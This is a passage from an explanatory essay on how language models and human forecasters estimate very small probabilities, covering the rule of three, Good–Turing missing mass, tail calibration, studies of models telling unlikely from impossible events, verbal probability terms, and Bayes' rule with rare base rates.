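Suppose a dam has a 99% chance of being sound and a 1% chance of having a hidden defect. If it is sound, it has a 0.01% chance of failing this year. If it has the defect, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of failure is about 0.11%, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of a defect. A forecaster who considered only the more likely case, that the dam is sound, would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of 11.

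Nobody can carry out this sum over all possible theories, so LawZero proposes to train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the result. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Text records what people say, which may not be true, so software would first rewrite the training text to separate facts from claims. A measurement would count as a fact, but "the dam is safe" would become "an engineer wrote in 2019 that the dam is safe". Whether the dam is safe would be a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor would have to estimate its probability as part of explaining why the engineer wrote the sentence.

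The training objective, $J$, measures how far a Predictor $Q$ is from the posterior probabilities $P_n$ that follow from the $n$ items of data:

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n$$

Any suitable formula must meet this requirement, and Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a particular one. The requirement implies a penalty for inconsistency, which next-token training lacks. If a Predictor gave the probabilities in the dam example but put the overall chance of failure at 0.01%, its answers could not all be correct posterior probabilities, so $J$ would be above zero.

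Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network's direct answers to be "potentially incoherent". They compare them to the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. The network produces each answer in one quick calculation, without working through the considerations that connect it to other answers. They therefore add a second component, the Explainer, which proposes relevant statements, such as "the dam has a hidden defect". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow from it, and the system averages the results. Current models may need this less than the proposal suggests. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them for this kind of consistency on probabilities between 10% and 90%, and the best two were within about 2 percentage points of full consistency on average.

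In proposing Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues also partly concede the first view. They would not start from an existing language model, because they think training on ordinary text teaches a system to imitate people. But they expect the same architectures and underlying data to be sufficient under a different training objective, so they do not see text itself as the obstacle.

The design has no tested implementation, and the argument that it would be accurate depends on enough data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's answers will converge on the posterior probabilities, and they measure any remaining error by subtracting one probability from the other. This is a weak standard for unlikely events. If the posterior probability is 0.01%, an answer of 0.1% is ten times too high but differs by only 0.09 percentage points. The posterior probabilities can also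 be wrong if the data are poor.

### Letting the model calculate

A model that can write and run code has less need for good intuition about small probabilities. Suppose a dam has three floodgates, each with a 5% chance of jamming in a flood. If the gates jam independently, the chance that all three jam is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The model can calculate this without knowing what a 1 in 8,000 chance is like or how often people write about one. For a more complicated system with no simple formula, it could simulate millions of floods and count the failures. It would need many runs, because even for the three-gate dam, a simulation of 1,000 floods would have an 88% chance of showing no triple failure.

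This answers much of the argument from improbable text, but the inputs still have to be right. If the chance of each gate jamming is 10%, the probability of a triple failure is 0.1%, eight times as high. If the original chance is right but ice also jams all three gates at once in one flood out of 1,000, the total is 0.11%, nine times as high, and a simulation that omits ice will give the wrong answer however many times it is run. Small probabilities are especially sensitive to such mistakes because they often come from multiplying several uncertain numbers.

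Potash's results suggest that, even without tools, models find it harder to supply the probabilities than to calculate with them. When the prompt stated every probability, the models' average error was 0.09 log-odds, or about 9% in the odds. When it used words such as "usually", the error was 0.69, or about a factor of two. Some of that error arises because such words do not correspond to exact numbers.

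### What the view predicts

If training and questioning are at fault, errors should shrink when developers use a proper scoring rule to reward models for forecasts that match real outcomes. They should also shrink when users ask clearer questions, take several samples or let the model use code. If post-training distorts probabilities in a regular way, a correction based on past forecasts should improve new ones.

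These improvements would have to work for unlikely events and carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer trivia questions. The larger models became very well calibrated on trivia but were often poorly calibrated on other tasks. Experiments that retrain forecasting models or change how they are questioned are therefore most informative when they include kinds of unlikely events that the training did not cover. If large errors remained after both better training and better questions, that would count against the view that training and questioning are at fault.

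## The case that rare events defeat any forecaster

The third view is that the difficulty comes from the events themselves. Rare events leave little evidence to learn from and little to check a forecast against, so people and statistical formulas should struggle with them as much as language models do. The argument relies on simple arithmetic about testing forecasts and a theorem about estimating the probability of things nobody has yet seen.

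### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 dams a 0.1% chance of failing this year, and none fails. That looks like a success, but it would hardly be surprising if the true chance were five times as high. If each dam fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ survive is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 dams, that is 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, 22% if it is 0.5% and 4.9% if it is 1%. By the usual convention, a result with less than a 5% chance counts as evidence against a rate, so this test rules out rates of about 1% or more, at 95% confidence, and nothing lower. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives, for small $p$:

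$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" as a regulatory requirement in drug safety, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

| Rate | Questions needed to rule it out, if nothing happens | Questions needed to estimate it to within about a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
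| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100,000 |

The last column is the number of questions that would produce ten events on average. Catching a serious underestimate can take fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 0.01% chance each, the chance that any of them happens is only 1%, so even one occurrence would be strong evidence against the forecasts. But if none happens, the true rate could still be 100 times the forecast.

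Few tests of human or machine forecasters come near these numbers. From 2011 the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament that posed about 100 to 150 questions a year. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses forecasts by 44 superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy, for 123 of the tournament's events. Of these, 23 happened, so most were probably not very unlikely. Even if none had happened, the result would have ruled out only rates above 2.4%. The comparisons of models with people described in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) used about 100 to 300 questions. According to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), forecasters have been shown to be useful only for events with probabilities of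 roughly 5% to 95%.

More questions would not help if too many of their outcomes were recorded incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when software looks up the outcomes. Suppose 10,000 events each have a 0.1% chance and the software gets 1% of outcomes wrong. About 10 events will happen, but the records will show about 110. A forecaster who said 1% would look well calibrated, and one who correctly said 0.1% would seem too low by a factor of 11.

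### When questions share a cause

The rule of three also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose 100 towns on the same river go 30 years without a flood. That makes 3,000 town-years, which seems to rule out an annual risk of 0.1%. But if any storm big enough to flood one town would flood them all, there are really only 30 observations, and they rule out only about 10%. When $n$ questions come in groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, a rough guide to the number of independent questions they are worth is:

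$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 3,000 town-years to about 275.

Forecasting questions often share causes. Paleka and colleagues point out that the 2024 American presidential election affected many political and economic questions about 2025, and that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost everything. They also report that about half of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting by models, came from a single database of armed conflicts (3,220 questions) and followed a few templates.

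Prediction markets provide far more data but have the same problem. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 8%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades to test whether buyers pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern that researchers have long reported in betting. They calculated the average return on contracts bought for less than 10 cents and held until the outcome was known.

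| Method of averaging | Average return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight every dollar equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Weight every contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Weight every group of related contracts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Depending on the method, buyers either overpaid for unlikely outcomes or got a bargain. The first interval is wide, despite about 100 million purchases at these prices, because it allows for related contracts winning or losing together. The three averages also measure different things, since groups with many contracts, and groups that attracted a lot of money, tended to have worse returns. The study's finest price breakdown puts all contracts below 1 cent in one band, so it cannot show whether market prices distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance.

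### The probability of what nobody has seen

Forecasters also have to allow for kinds of events that have never occurred. Suppose an engineer has records of 20 dam failures. Overtopping caused nine, seepage five and jammed gates three, while an earthquake, a landslide and burrowing animals caused one each. The **missing mass** is the total probability that the next failure will have a cause that is not on this list. Simply counting past cases would put it at zero, which is surely too low. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed as wartime codebreakers, is the share of the sample that consists of things seen exactly once:

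$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{\text{number of causes seen once}}{\text{number of failures}} = \frac{3}{20} = 15\%$$

The estimate makes sense because three of the 20 failures each had a cause that appeared in none of the other 19, so 15% of the failures would have surprised someone who knew about all the others. The same method gave the 20% figure for new lunches in the discussion of invented facts. It gives only the total probability of unseen causes, not what they are or how likely each one is. If every cause on the list had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero.

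A fully successful method would come within any chosen percentage of the true missing mass, with any chosen level of confidence, once the sample was large enough. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved that for every method there is some distribution on which it keeps falling short of this standard at ever larger sample sizes.

Mossel and Ohannessian's proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample even though their missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5. In the dam example, the same records could come from a world where unseen causes have a total probability of 0.7% or one where they have 0.5%. A method that uses only the records must give the same estimate in both worlds, and no single number is within 16% of both. They also proved a similar result for the chance that the next observation will exceed the largest one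 so far, such as a flood higher than any on record.

This theorem is easy to overinterpret. The gap between 0.7% and 0.5% is small compared with the tenfold errors that matter in the tail, and the proof guarantees a failure in only about one sample in 10,000, although Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the highest figure. More importantly, the theorem applies to methods that use nothing except the sample, whereas an engineer also knows how dams work and a language model has been trained on text about them.

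### Assumptions that make estimation possible

Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that learning about rare events requires further assumptions. One is that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that there are very many rare outcomes. New outcomes then keep turning up, so the Good–Turing estimate has plenty of them to count. Another is that the probabilities follow a simple formula. For example, if each outcome is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before, a forecaster can estimate that fraction from the common outcomes and use it to calculate the probabilities of the rare ones. The data can't fully confirm such an assumption, since a different distribution could have produced the same sample.

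Physical laws are a more secure basis for estimating the chance of a rare event. Astronomers can use the law of gravity and an asteroid's position and velocity to estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth, without waiting to count impacts.

Decomposition is useful when an unlikely event happens through a series of more likely steps. Suppose a reservoir rises above its first warning mark in one simulated storm out of ten, passes the second mark in one out of ten of those, and overflows in one out of ten of those. The probability of overflow is then 0.1%. Running 1,000 simulations at each step, 3,000 in all, estimates this probability about as precisely as 37,000 simulations of the whole storm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar method for rare language model outputs, in which cases that fall short of each level are discarded and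 new ones are resampled from those that reach it. The method requires restarting the process from an intermediate stage, which is impossible with a war.

**Extreme-value models** extrapolate from large observations to even larger ones. For many distributions, once a quantity $Y$ has passed a high threshold $t$, the chance that it exceeds the threshold by more than $x$ is approximately:

$$P(Y > t + x \mid Y > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

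Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail shrinks. Suppose a river rises above 4 metres in one year out of ten, $\sigma$ is half a metre, and we want the annual chance that it rises above 6 metres. That chance is 0.53% if $\xi$ is 0.2, 0.18% if $\xi$ is close to 0, and 0.003% if $\xi$ is −0.2. Telling these values of $\xi$ apart would take dozens of floods above 4 metres, which means centuries of records. The model gives an estimate, but a small error in $\xi$ can change it by a factor of more than 100.

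Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that forecasting tournaments cannot tell us how much harm to expect from rare events. Forecasters in a tournament predict whether an event will happen, but the harm depends on its size, and a "war" may kill 200 people or a million. They also show that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the event. When the chance of more than $K$ deaths is proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$, halving the probability multiplies the corresponding number of deaths by $2^{1/\alpha}$. That is a factor of 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and they estimate that $\alpha$ is well below 1 for pandemics and wars.

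Taleb and colleagues mainly dispute the usefulness of such probabilities. They accept that yes-or-no forecasts suit elections and sport, and their argument does not show that it is impossible to estimate the chance of a clearly defined disaster. They were answering the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had defended forecasting tournaments and who regards better short-run probabilities and planning for systemic risks as complementary.

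Any calculation of a tiny probability is also limited by the chance that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe $X$ at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument, $A$, is sound:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed rate of flaws may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A second, independent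 argument for the same conclusion would reduce the problem. For a forecast of 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

### Calibrated overall but wrong in the tail

Statisticians often forecast a range of possible outcomes, such as the heights a river might reach, and call the most extreme ones the "tail". A standard test of calibration is to check where each actual outcome falls within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of outcomes will fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, 10% in the next tenth, and so on.

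A forecaster can pass this test and still be badly wrong about extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose a river's level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. Each day a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to predict that the level is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 metre, or anywhere between 0 and 2 metres. The true level always falls in the upper half of the first range or the lower half of the second. Over many days the outcomes are spread evenly across the forecast ranges, so the forecaster passes. But on average the forecasts give a 25.5% chance of a level above 0.99 metres, when the true chance is 1%.

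**Tail calibration** requires two things above a high threshold. The first is that extreme outcomes happen as often as the forecasts imply. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that forecast $i$ gives to an outcome of at most $t$, this means that the occurrence ratio should be close to 1:

$$\text{occurrence ratio} = \frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \big(1 - F_i(t)\big)}$$

The second requirement is that when an outcome passes the threshold, its severity matches the forecast. Only the first requirement applies to yes-or-no questions. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by what happens as the threshold rises towards the most extreme possible outcome. They note that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong tail, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a forecast's tail is right.

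The problem also occurs in practice. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of record-breaking heat around the world in 2022. After a standard statistical correction, a leading European physics-based system looked well calibrated overall, but records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted. Without the correction, they occurred 1.48 times as often as predicted. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found that three types of statistical and machine-learning model were miscalibrated for extreme wind speeds in Britain, and that more flexible models did not solve the problem. Penalising errors in the tail during training improved calibration for extreme winds but made the forecasts worse overall.

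### Errors that ten bins hide

Researchers who test language models commonly sort forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. In each bin, they compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts, to get the **binned calibration error**. This method puts every forecast below 10% into a single bin.

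Suppose 5,000 sound dams each have a 0.02% chance of failing, and 5,000 defective ones each have a 2% chance. About 101 of the 10,000 will fail, or 1.01%. A forecaster who mixes up the two groups gives 2% to the sound dams and 0.02% to the defective ones. The average forecast is still 1.01%, so if all the forecasts fall in the same bin, the binned calibration error is about zero, even though every forecast is wrong by a factor of 100. Errors that don't cancel out also look small on this measure, because a tenfold error in the forecast of a rare event can be less than one percentage point.

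Binning can also make a good forecaster look bad. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, exactly one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one of the five favourites is elected, which is 20% of them rather than 10%. The 100 questions share a single outcome, which is far too little evidence to judge calibration.

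Narrower bins at the bottom of the scale would reveal more, but each would need thousands of questions. Even bins of ordinary width can hold too few. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) sorted 178 Polymarket questions into ten bins and found the largest error in the 20% to 30% bin, where 12% of the 33 events happened. It concluded that the whole dataset is too small to establish whether unlikely outcomes are overpriced.

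### Small probabilities that people can know

Some tiny probabilities are easy to know precisely. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so one ticket has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. Nobody has to watch millions of draws to check this. The figure is also fairly safe from the kind of hidden flaw that Ord and colleagues describe, because even if the draw were rigged, someone who didn't know which numbers it favoured would have no reason to change their estimate.

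Counting equally likely possibilities gives the probability of a particular card deal or random password. A particular atom is also very unlikely to decay in the next second, but physicists can measure the decay rate by watching trillions of atoms. Other events are rare in each case but common overall. A crash on any one flight is extremely unlikely, but the 83 plane crashes in the American statistics for 2006 are enough to estimate that year's rate to within about 20%. Good records make it possible to estimate the rates of rare side effects of widely used drugs in the same way.

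AI forecasts of extreme weather seriously challenge the view that rare events defeat every forecaster. In the study of record-breaking heat, forecasts three days ahead from Google's WeatherNext 2 had an occurrence ratio of about 0.97. A record meant a temperature above anything in 39 years of data for the same place, month and time of day, which in a stable climate would happen about once in 1,200 readings. But the models learned from an enormous number of past readings, and a heatwave is often visible three days in advance, so many of the forecast probabilities may have been well above 1%. The occurrence ratio also compares only totals, so errors that cancel out would not show up in it.

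The view is therefore most convincing for events with no reliable count, no known physical rate and no measured series of steps leading to them. A nuclear war or a new kind of pandemic fits this description. Dam failures are in between, since past failures are on record but every dam is different.

### What the view predicts about models and people

If the events themselves cause the difficulty, models should do about as badly as well-informed people on unlikely events with no reliable base rate, and better training or questioning should make little difference. Both should be able to do well when counts or physical laws determine the answer. Human estimates are an unstable standard for this comparison because they also change with the format of the question.

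The view that rare events defeat any forecaster cannot explain mistakes a model makes when the prompt contains the answer. The small Qwen model did not lack data about coins when it put 67.8% on heads after reading that the coin landed heads 0.5% of the time. The view also cannot explain why a model would do much worse than people with the same information about the same events.

If some events surprise every forecaster, people's errors should be correlated about as strongly as models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This suggests that the models share faults of their own, perhaps from similar training. However, the human figures come from other research, and random variation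 in individual guesses would also lower them. The result is also not specific to unlikely events. Because the models' errors are so strongly correlated, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. If individual errors are equally large, averaging the forecasts of three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the average squared error by only about 15%, compared with 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

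## Do models tell the unlikely from the impossible?

Some sentences about impossible events sound more natural than sentences about rare ones. If training on text teaches a model only which words go together, the model should rate the more natural-sounding sentence as more likely, even when it describes something impossible. If the model has learned about events, it should rate the rare event as more likely than the impossible one. A model that couldn't do this would be unable to distinguish a rare side effect of a drug from one that no drug could cause.

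### When related words describe something impossible

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences that differ in one word. In one set, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." ends in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The first three endings are possible, though only "doctor" is typical. The last two are impossible because objects don't discover things. "Doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related in meaning to the rest of the sentence, while "guest" and "stamp" are not.

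The researchers tested whether a model gave the possible sentence in each pair a higher token probability than the impossible one. They used dozens of models with up to 14 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. All the models had only been pre-trained. Guessing would get 50% of the 154 English pairs right.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs ranked correctly, worst to best model |
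|---|---|---|
| Typical, related (doctor) | Unrelated (stamp) | 95% to 100% |
| Typical, related (doctor) | Related (medication) | 86% to 98% |
| Atypical, related (patient) | Unrelated (stamp) | 87% to 99% |
| Atypical, related (patient) | Related (medication) | 69% to 79% |
| Atypical, unrelated (guest) | Unrelated (stamp) | 68% to 85% |
| Atypical, unrelated (guest) | Related (medication) | 17% to 43% |

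In the last comparison, every model did worse than guessing. The models tended to assign a higher probability to a car that "was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to one given a ticket "by the explorer". On 57 similar pairs in Mandarin, scores ranged from 22% to 50%. Relatedness and typicality both affected the English results, even after the researchers controlled for how common each word was.

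Larger models were no better at this. Michaelov and colleagues also followed the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. The models improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on the hardest one.

This result could be expected from LeBrun and colleagues' work with artificial languages, in which models gave too little probability to rare but sensible sentences and too much to nonsense. But it doesn't show that the models represent brakes as able to issue parking tickets. Almost nobody writes either sentence, so training does little to make a model rank them correctly. A person asked to guess the next word in a passage about a car might also try "brake" before "explorer". The test also covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living thing can do.

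### From probable to inconceivable

A second study, *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), got a more favourable result from the same kind of measurement. The researchers wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. The endings made the event probable, improbable, physically impossible or inconceivable, meaning that nobody could imagine it happening in any world. The researchers asked 149 people to sort the phrases into these categories, and another 50 to rate how likely the events were on a slider from "extremely unlikely" (recorded as 0) to "extremely likely" (100).

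| Category | "Chilling a drink using ..." | Answers that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, assigned lower token probabilities on average to each successive category, from "ice" to "yesterday". A simpler program that relied on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which phrases people have already written. The frequency of single words cannot explain the result either, because the inconceivable endings were more common in text than the others.

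The two studies are compatible. Related words usually describe possible events, so a model that relies partly on relatedness will get the categories right on average. But Michaelov and colleagues chose sentences in which the words describing the impossible event were more closely related than those describing the possible one.

Yet the models' success in *Shades of Zero* is a reason to doubt that token probability measures how likely an event is. People give impossible and inconceivable events almost the same probability, near zero. The models' token probabilities varied widely among those events, and were lower for "yesterday" than for "fire". Since neither event ever happens, that gap cannot reflect how often they happen. Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite problem. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", the word "dragon" is extremely probable, although dragons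 do not exist. Reporting bias is a further complication, though here the models did rank commonplace events above unusual ones.

The improbable events were also not very improbable. Their average rating was 45.6, far above 5%, though a slider without numbers is only a rough guide to probability. The study therefore compares unusual events with impossible ones and provides little evidence about the unlikely events between them.

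### What the models represent internally

A model can contain information that doesn't show in its token probabilities. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence. They paired phrases from *Shades of Zero*, such as a probable event with an impossible one, and recorded the numbers at each sentence's final full stop. They then subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction from "impossible" to "probable". They could then classify two new sentences by checking which lay further along that direction.

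In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat token probabilities on every distinction tested. It was also reliable on traps from the same source as Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences, where token probabilities again favored the wrong sentences.

Lepori and colleagues predicted what share of people would call a scenario possible, using either Gemma 2 9B's internal directions or its token probabilities. The difference is clearest in an example about staying awake.

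| "Someone is about to stay awake for ..." | People who said it was possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Token probability barely distinguishes five hours from five years, presumably because the sentences are so alike. The internal directions put the three in the right order, though 25% is still much too high for five years. The same model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 17% on Michaelov and colleagues' hardest comparison, so that low score was at least partly due to the measurement.

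This supports the view that models contain more information than their answers reflect. But the researchers needed labelled examples to find the directions, and this information helps a user only if it affects the answer. Preliminary evidence suggests that it can. When Lepori and colleagues shifted a small Gemma model's activations towards "impossible" as it completed "Someone fed the child with a", its suggestions changed from "spoon" and "bottle of milk" to "new song" and "video game".

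### Asking current models directly

Three studies from 2026 asked newer models questions directly, as most users do. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of asking about the same everyday events. One question was how likely people are to be in tears when they thank their boss. The options were "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", which the researchers merged into two categories for the analysis. They used token probabilities for some models, direct answers for others, and answers after step-by-step reasoning for others, for a total of 28 combinations of model and method.

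A score of 0 means a model agreed with people only as often as chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51). If the two answers were equally common, a score of 0.5 would mean agreeing with people 75% of the time.

Chi and colleagues conclude that most models lack the common-sense knowledge the task requires. That may be too harsh, because the standard was a majority vote of three people and many of the events were borderline. The study paired each event meant to be typical with one meant to be atypical, but at least two of the three people agreed with both labels in only 36% of the newly written pairs. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably cases where people also disagree.

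Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used a finer scale, from 0 to 100, and at least 25 people per question. They tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question was how likely it was that traffic was largely unaffected after an accident on the highway. The models' answers were closest to people's for events that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They were furthest from people's in the middle of the scale, which the models rarely used.

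This result is less encouraging for unlikely events than it sounds, because the study measured agreement in percentage points. A model's estimate of 1% would count as close to a human estimate of 4%.

Current models still struggle to tell the unlikely from the implausible. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) had models grade the plausibility of sentences that differ only in who performs an action. A goalkeeper catching a football by hand on the pitch is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, an ice hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. More reasoning generally brought models closer to human judgements, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with eight human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another. But on the "somewhat implausible" sentences, the best model was right only 57% of the time. These sentences were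 among those people disagreed on most, so a perfect score might not mean much.

Wording strongly influences token probabilities, and in small models it can outweigh whether an event is possible at all. This doesn't necessarily extend to the answers that large models state, since the best of them now grade everyday events roughly as people do. However, none of the three 2026 studies repeated the parking-ticket test on a current model. They also compared models with human opinion rather than with how often events happened, so a model could do well on all of them without being able to distinguish a 1% probability from a 0.01% one.

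### Putting a number on "unlikely"

Models often describe chances in words before, or instead of, giving a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested how 19 models translate between the two. The researchers used eleven expressions, from "impossible" through "even chance" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for a whole number from 0 to 100, and ten more times for a number with a short explanation. They compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

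The models put the expressions in the same order as people, and nearly always gave 0 for "impossible" when they didn't have to give an explanation. But most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. They also gave "likely" and "probable" higher numbers, but the gap was about 2 points smaller on average, a difference that could be due to chance. As a result, the models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96, while people's add up to 85.

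The human averages are not correct answers, since "unlikely" has no fixed numerical meaning. The mismatch can still mislead people who read a model's answers. If a model calls a 20% risk of a side effect "unlikely" and a patient takes that to mean 15%, the patient will underestimate the risk even if the model's estimate was correct.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent from one run to the next, but it also made the models differ more from one another and did not remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" near 0, sometimes at 50 and once at 90. Another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, once gave the probability of the prompt's text instead of the probability of the event. It put "almost certain" at 1% and explained that the exact wording of the prompt would hardly ever occur in ordinary text.

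The researchers then asked each model for a word or phrase that described a given number, and in a separate query asked what number that phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off from the original number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. GPT-5.4 nano's were off by 27, slightly worse than the 25 it would have averaged by always answering 50.

Even a 4.5-point error is large for unlikely events, because it can turn an estimate of 1% into 5.5%, more than five times the original. The test can't show how often this happens, because it used 30 numbers spread over the whole range, and only one or two would normally fall below 5. It also allowed only whole numbers, so a model couldn't express 0.1%.

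Some loss is unavoidable when one phrase covers many probabilities. Suppose a model uses "very unlikely" for everything from $a$ to $b$ and later turns the phrase back into a single number. The choice that keeps the largest possible error smallest, measured as a ratio, is

$$\hat{p} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad \text{largest error} = \sqrt{b/a}$$

If the phrase covers 0.01% to 1%, the best single estimate is 0.1%, which can still be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A more careful second step cannot recover the information lost in the first.

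Errors multiply when a model reasons through several steps, as with the dam's three floodgates. If it labels each of three necessary steps "unlikely" given the ones before, the overall chance is 0.8% if "unlikely" means 20% and 0.1% if it means 10%. A model can avoid this by writing a number at every step, such as "1 in 10" or "1 in 2,000", provided it calculates with those numbers correctly.

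## Can models work out small probabilities when the numbers are given?

Problems that state every number are the simplest test of a model's arithmetic with small probabilities. They have exact answers, and the model doesn't need to know how often anything happens in the world. If models get these problems right, their errors on real events must come from starting with the wrong numbers or from not doing the calculation.

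### Bayes' rule and a rare disease

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it (the hit rate) and for 10% of people who don't (the false-positive rate). Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid +) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = 8.3\%$$

Counting people makes this less surprising. It also shows what happens when the disease affects only 1 person in 10,000.

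| Out of 1,000,000 people | Base rate 1% | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10,000 | 100 |
| Have the disease and test positive | 9,000 | 90 |
| Healthy but test positive | 99,000 | 99,990 |
| Share of positives who have the disease | 8.3% | 0.09% |

A shorter route uses odds. The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, and it multiplies the odds:

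$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

With the more common disease, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. With the rarer one, odds of 1 to 9,999 become 1 to 1,111. The positive result adds about 2.2 to the log-odds in both cases. When the base rate is very small, the answer is close to nine times the base rate, so a tenfold error in the base rate produces a tenfold error in the answer.

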